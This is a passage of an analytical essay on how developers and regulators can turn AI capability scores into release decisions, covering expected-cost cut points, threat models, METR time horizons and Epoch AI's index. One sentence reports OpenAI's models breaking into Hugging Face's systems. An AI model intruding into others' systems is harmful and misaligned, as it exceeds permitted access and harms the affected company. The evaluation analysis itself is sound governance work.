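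A dimensional scheme still requires yes-or-no decisions. In *Moving beyond categories and dimensions in personality pathology assessment and diagnosis*, Huprich (2018) points out that clinicians using a severity scale still have to decide whether each level applies. He accepts that dimensions are more reliable but objects that nobody had defined how extreme a trait must be to count as pathological. For example, it is unclear whether someone who gambles excessively has a personality disorder if they score high on impulsivity but normally on every related trait. Huprich also compares traits to the materials of a house. A full list of bricks, timber and glass is accurate, but "bungalow" tells people more quickly what the house is like.

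Later evaluations have been moderately encouraging. Huprich cites a meta-analysis that found the DSM-5 trait questionnaire reliable and valid, though most of the studies did not involve patients. Research since then has tended to support the trait model. In a 2019 study by Hansen and colleagues, 163 mental health professionals rated ICD-11's approach to personality disorders as slightly more useful than its predecessor's. There has been less time to learn how it works in routine care. Scottish mental health services adopted ICD-11 in November 2022, and Germany plans to introduce it in 2027. The DSM's 2022 revision kept the old categories.

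### Where to put the cut point

A decision to release or withhold an AI model is also yes or no, so a developer that uses a continuous score has to choose a cutoff. The choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous. C_false is the cost of a false alarm, in which the developer withholds a safe model, and C_miss is the cost of releasing a dangerous one. If the developer withholds the model, it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it releases the model, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Withholding is the cheaper choice when

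p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed danger is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut point is a 1/51 probability of danger, or about 2%. A developer that waited to act until danger was more likely than not would be treating the two mistakes as equally bad.

The rule leads to many false alarms. Suppose 100 models each have a 3% chance of being dangerous. Withholding them all would catch about three dangerous models and block about 97 safe ones. If blocking a safe model counts as 1 unit of harm and releasing a dangerous one counts as 50, the total harm is about 97 from withholding them all and about 150 from releasing them all. A long run of false alarms therefore does not prove that the cut point is too strict.

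The rule gives a probability, and the developer still has to find the matching test score. Suppose the probability of danger follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at a score of 80:

p = σ((score − 80) / 10)

| Cost of a missed danger, compared with a false alarm | Cut point as a probability | Cut point as a score |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 80 |
| 10 times | 9% | 57 |
| 50 times | 2% | 41 |
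| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 11 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how much the cut point can depend on the estimate of relative harm. Raising that estimate from 50 times to 1,000 times lowers the cut point by 30 points, far more than the error in many tests. The cut point also depends on the shape of the curve. If the 10 in the formula were 20, the cut point for an estimate of 50 times would be 2 instead of 41. Developers know least about this low end of the curve, because danger is unlikely there.

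A graded score is most useful when the developer has more than two options. Suppose monitoring users causes a hundredth of the loss that withholding a model does, and would prevent half the harm. If a missed danger still causes 50 times the loss of a false alarm, monitoring is worthwhile once the probability of danger exceeds about 0.04%. Withholding would prevent the other half of the harm, so it becomes worthwhile at about 4%. The developer would monitor a model with a 1% chance of being dangerous and withhold one with a 5% chance. If an evaluator reported only "below threshold" for both, the developer couldn't make that distinction.

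### The costs come from a threat model

Estimating C_miss and C_false requires a threat model and a judgment about what a restriction would prevent. Neither value can be read from an extracted factor or a category average.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research organisation CSIS, lists what an evaluation should report to policymakers: the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that the actor already has, and the bottleneck that the model weakens. The evaluation should also cover how the model changes the speed, scale or reliability of an attack, which physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders. The outcome determines most of C_miss. The actor, the bottleneck and the remaining obstacles affect p, and the benefit to defenders is part of C_false.

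Two studies described by CSIS show why the remaining obstacles matter. In one, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus when they used an advanced AI model instead of the internet alone. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, about 34% of the AI group would have. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a series of steps. A trial of that size could miss a moderate effect, and newer models may help more. Still, a regulator who used only the protocol result would probably overestimate the danger from a novice working alone. That result would be more relevant to assessing a group that already had a skilled technician.

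AI can greatly help cybersecurity defenders. AI systems in a US government competition found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches. After OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Withholding a model that is good at this work deprives defenders of that help and reduces the developer's sales.

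These differences make it hard to use one general score for every hazard. Suppose a missed danger does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm in biology but only 5 times as much in cybersecurity, partly because a false alarm there would hurt defenders so much. The cut points are then a 2% probability of danger in biology and 17% in cybersecurity. The same general score also corresponds to a different probability of danger in each field. The regulator would therefore need a separate cut point and a separate curve relating score to probability for each field, which would bring back the risk categories.

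Experts who use categories also need these estimates. A threshold can specify an actor and a harm without specifying how sure a developer must be that a model has crossed it. Anthropic applied weapons safeguards to some models when it could not rule out the need for them, which implies a low cut point. It has not published a probability or a cost ratio, so outsiders can't check whether it treats each hazard consistently.

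### A score in hours

Some dimensions, such as METR's time horizon, are easier to explain to decision makers than others. The time horizon expresses an AI model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

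To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(α − β log₂ t)

Here t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how quickly success falls each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the t at which the curve crosses one half. A model with a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 0.6 would succeed on about 86% of one-hour tasks and 14% of 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 1.6 hours, so the reported horizon depends heavily on which success rate METR uses.

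The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

Many people could roughly guess what 27 hours of skilled work involves, but they could also easily misread the figure. It measures how hard a task is, and models usually finish much faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, so an employee who knows the code might need far less time. One of the method's main authors warned in a January note that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only if the success rate is above 98% (METR, 2026).

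The figure also applies only to certain kinds of task. According to the same note, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. Some of METR's new tests required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

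METR's estimates for individual models are imprecise. It estimated 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an uncertainty interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even Cotra (2026), who works at METR, did not take the Opus 4.6 figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The old test suite had few long tasks. In March, METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks in total, none longer than 30 hours, and it later labelled any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. The newer suite has longer tasks.

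The trend in time horizons is much more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. At the current pace, models take a little over four months to improve by that much. That error alone could therefore lead a regulator who set a threshold in hours to act about four months too early or too late.

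Hours are also a less even scale of difficulty than they seem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how difficult METR's older tasks were for AI models and compared this with how long the tasks take people. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

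### A score in index points

An abstract capability index is not measured in a real-world unit such as hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that this lets Epoch AI's index combine many benchmarks but makes the index harder to interpret. Its scale is arbitrary, so adding 100 to every model's score and every benchmark's difficulty would not change its predictions.

The relative size of two improvements also depends on an assumption. Suppose three models score 50%, 90% and 99% on a benchmark. An analyst has to assume a curve to turn these percentages into positions on a scale, and the curve determines how the gain from 50% to 90% compares with the gain from 90% to 99%.

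| Assumed curve | From 50% to 90% | From 90% to 99% | Larger step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in Epoch AI's index | 2.20 | 2.40 | The second |
| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | The first |

Both curves are S-shaped and hard to tell apart without a lot of data, yet progress has sped up slightly under one and slowed down under the other. An index built from many overlapping benchmarks is less sensitive to the choice of curve, but it still has to assume one. Its ranking of models is therefore more reliable than the distances it shows between them.

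Time horizons can also mislead readers about the size of an improvement. An increase from 8 hours to 16 adds as many hours as all earlier progress combined, but on a scale of doublings it is the same size as an increase from 1 hour to 2. The same progress may therefore look explosive to an official who sees it graphed in hours and steady to one who sees it graphed in doublings or index points.

An executive can't tell from a high index score what a model can do at work, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its index.

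A score in hours is easier to compare with a threat model than a score in points. Suppose the intrusion in a threat model would take a skilled professional 40 hours. Evaluators can compare that with an AI model's time horizon on cybersecurity tasks, as long as the tasks resemble the intrusion. To use an index score of 155, they would first need other evidence of what models at that level can do. Neither number helps much with a biological attack, where the hardest step may be growing a virus in a laboratory.

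### How decision makers read the results

METR's graph helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from US senator Bernie Sanders, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it widely on social media, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's own cautions don't support that conclusion. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review also considers the graph often misinterpreted.

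These accounts are evidence that a simple unit attracts attention. They don't measure how officials or executives interpret a result, or whether seeing it in another form would change their decisions.

Researchers could test this in much the same way that they tested classifications on clinicians. They could randomly assign officials to see the same model's results reported as a category with a threshold, a time horizon or an index score. Each official would estimate the probability of a specific harm and choose a safeguard, and the researchers could compare these answers with those of specialists who had seen all the evidence. They could also ask the officials whether a 27-hour horizon means that a company can leave a model to work alone for a day.
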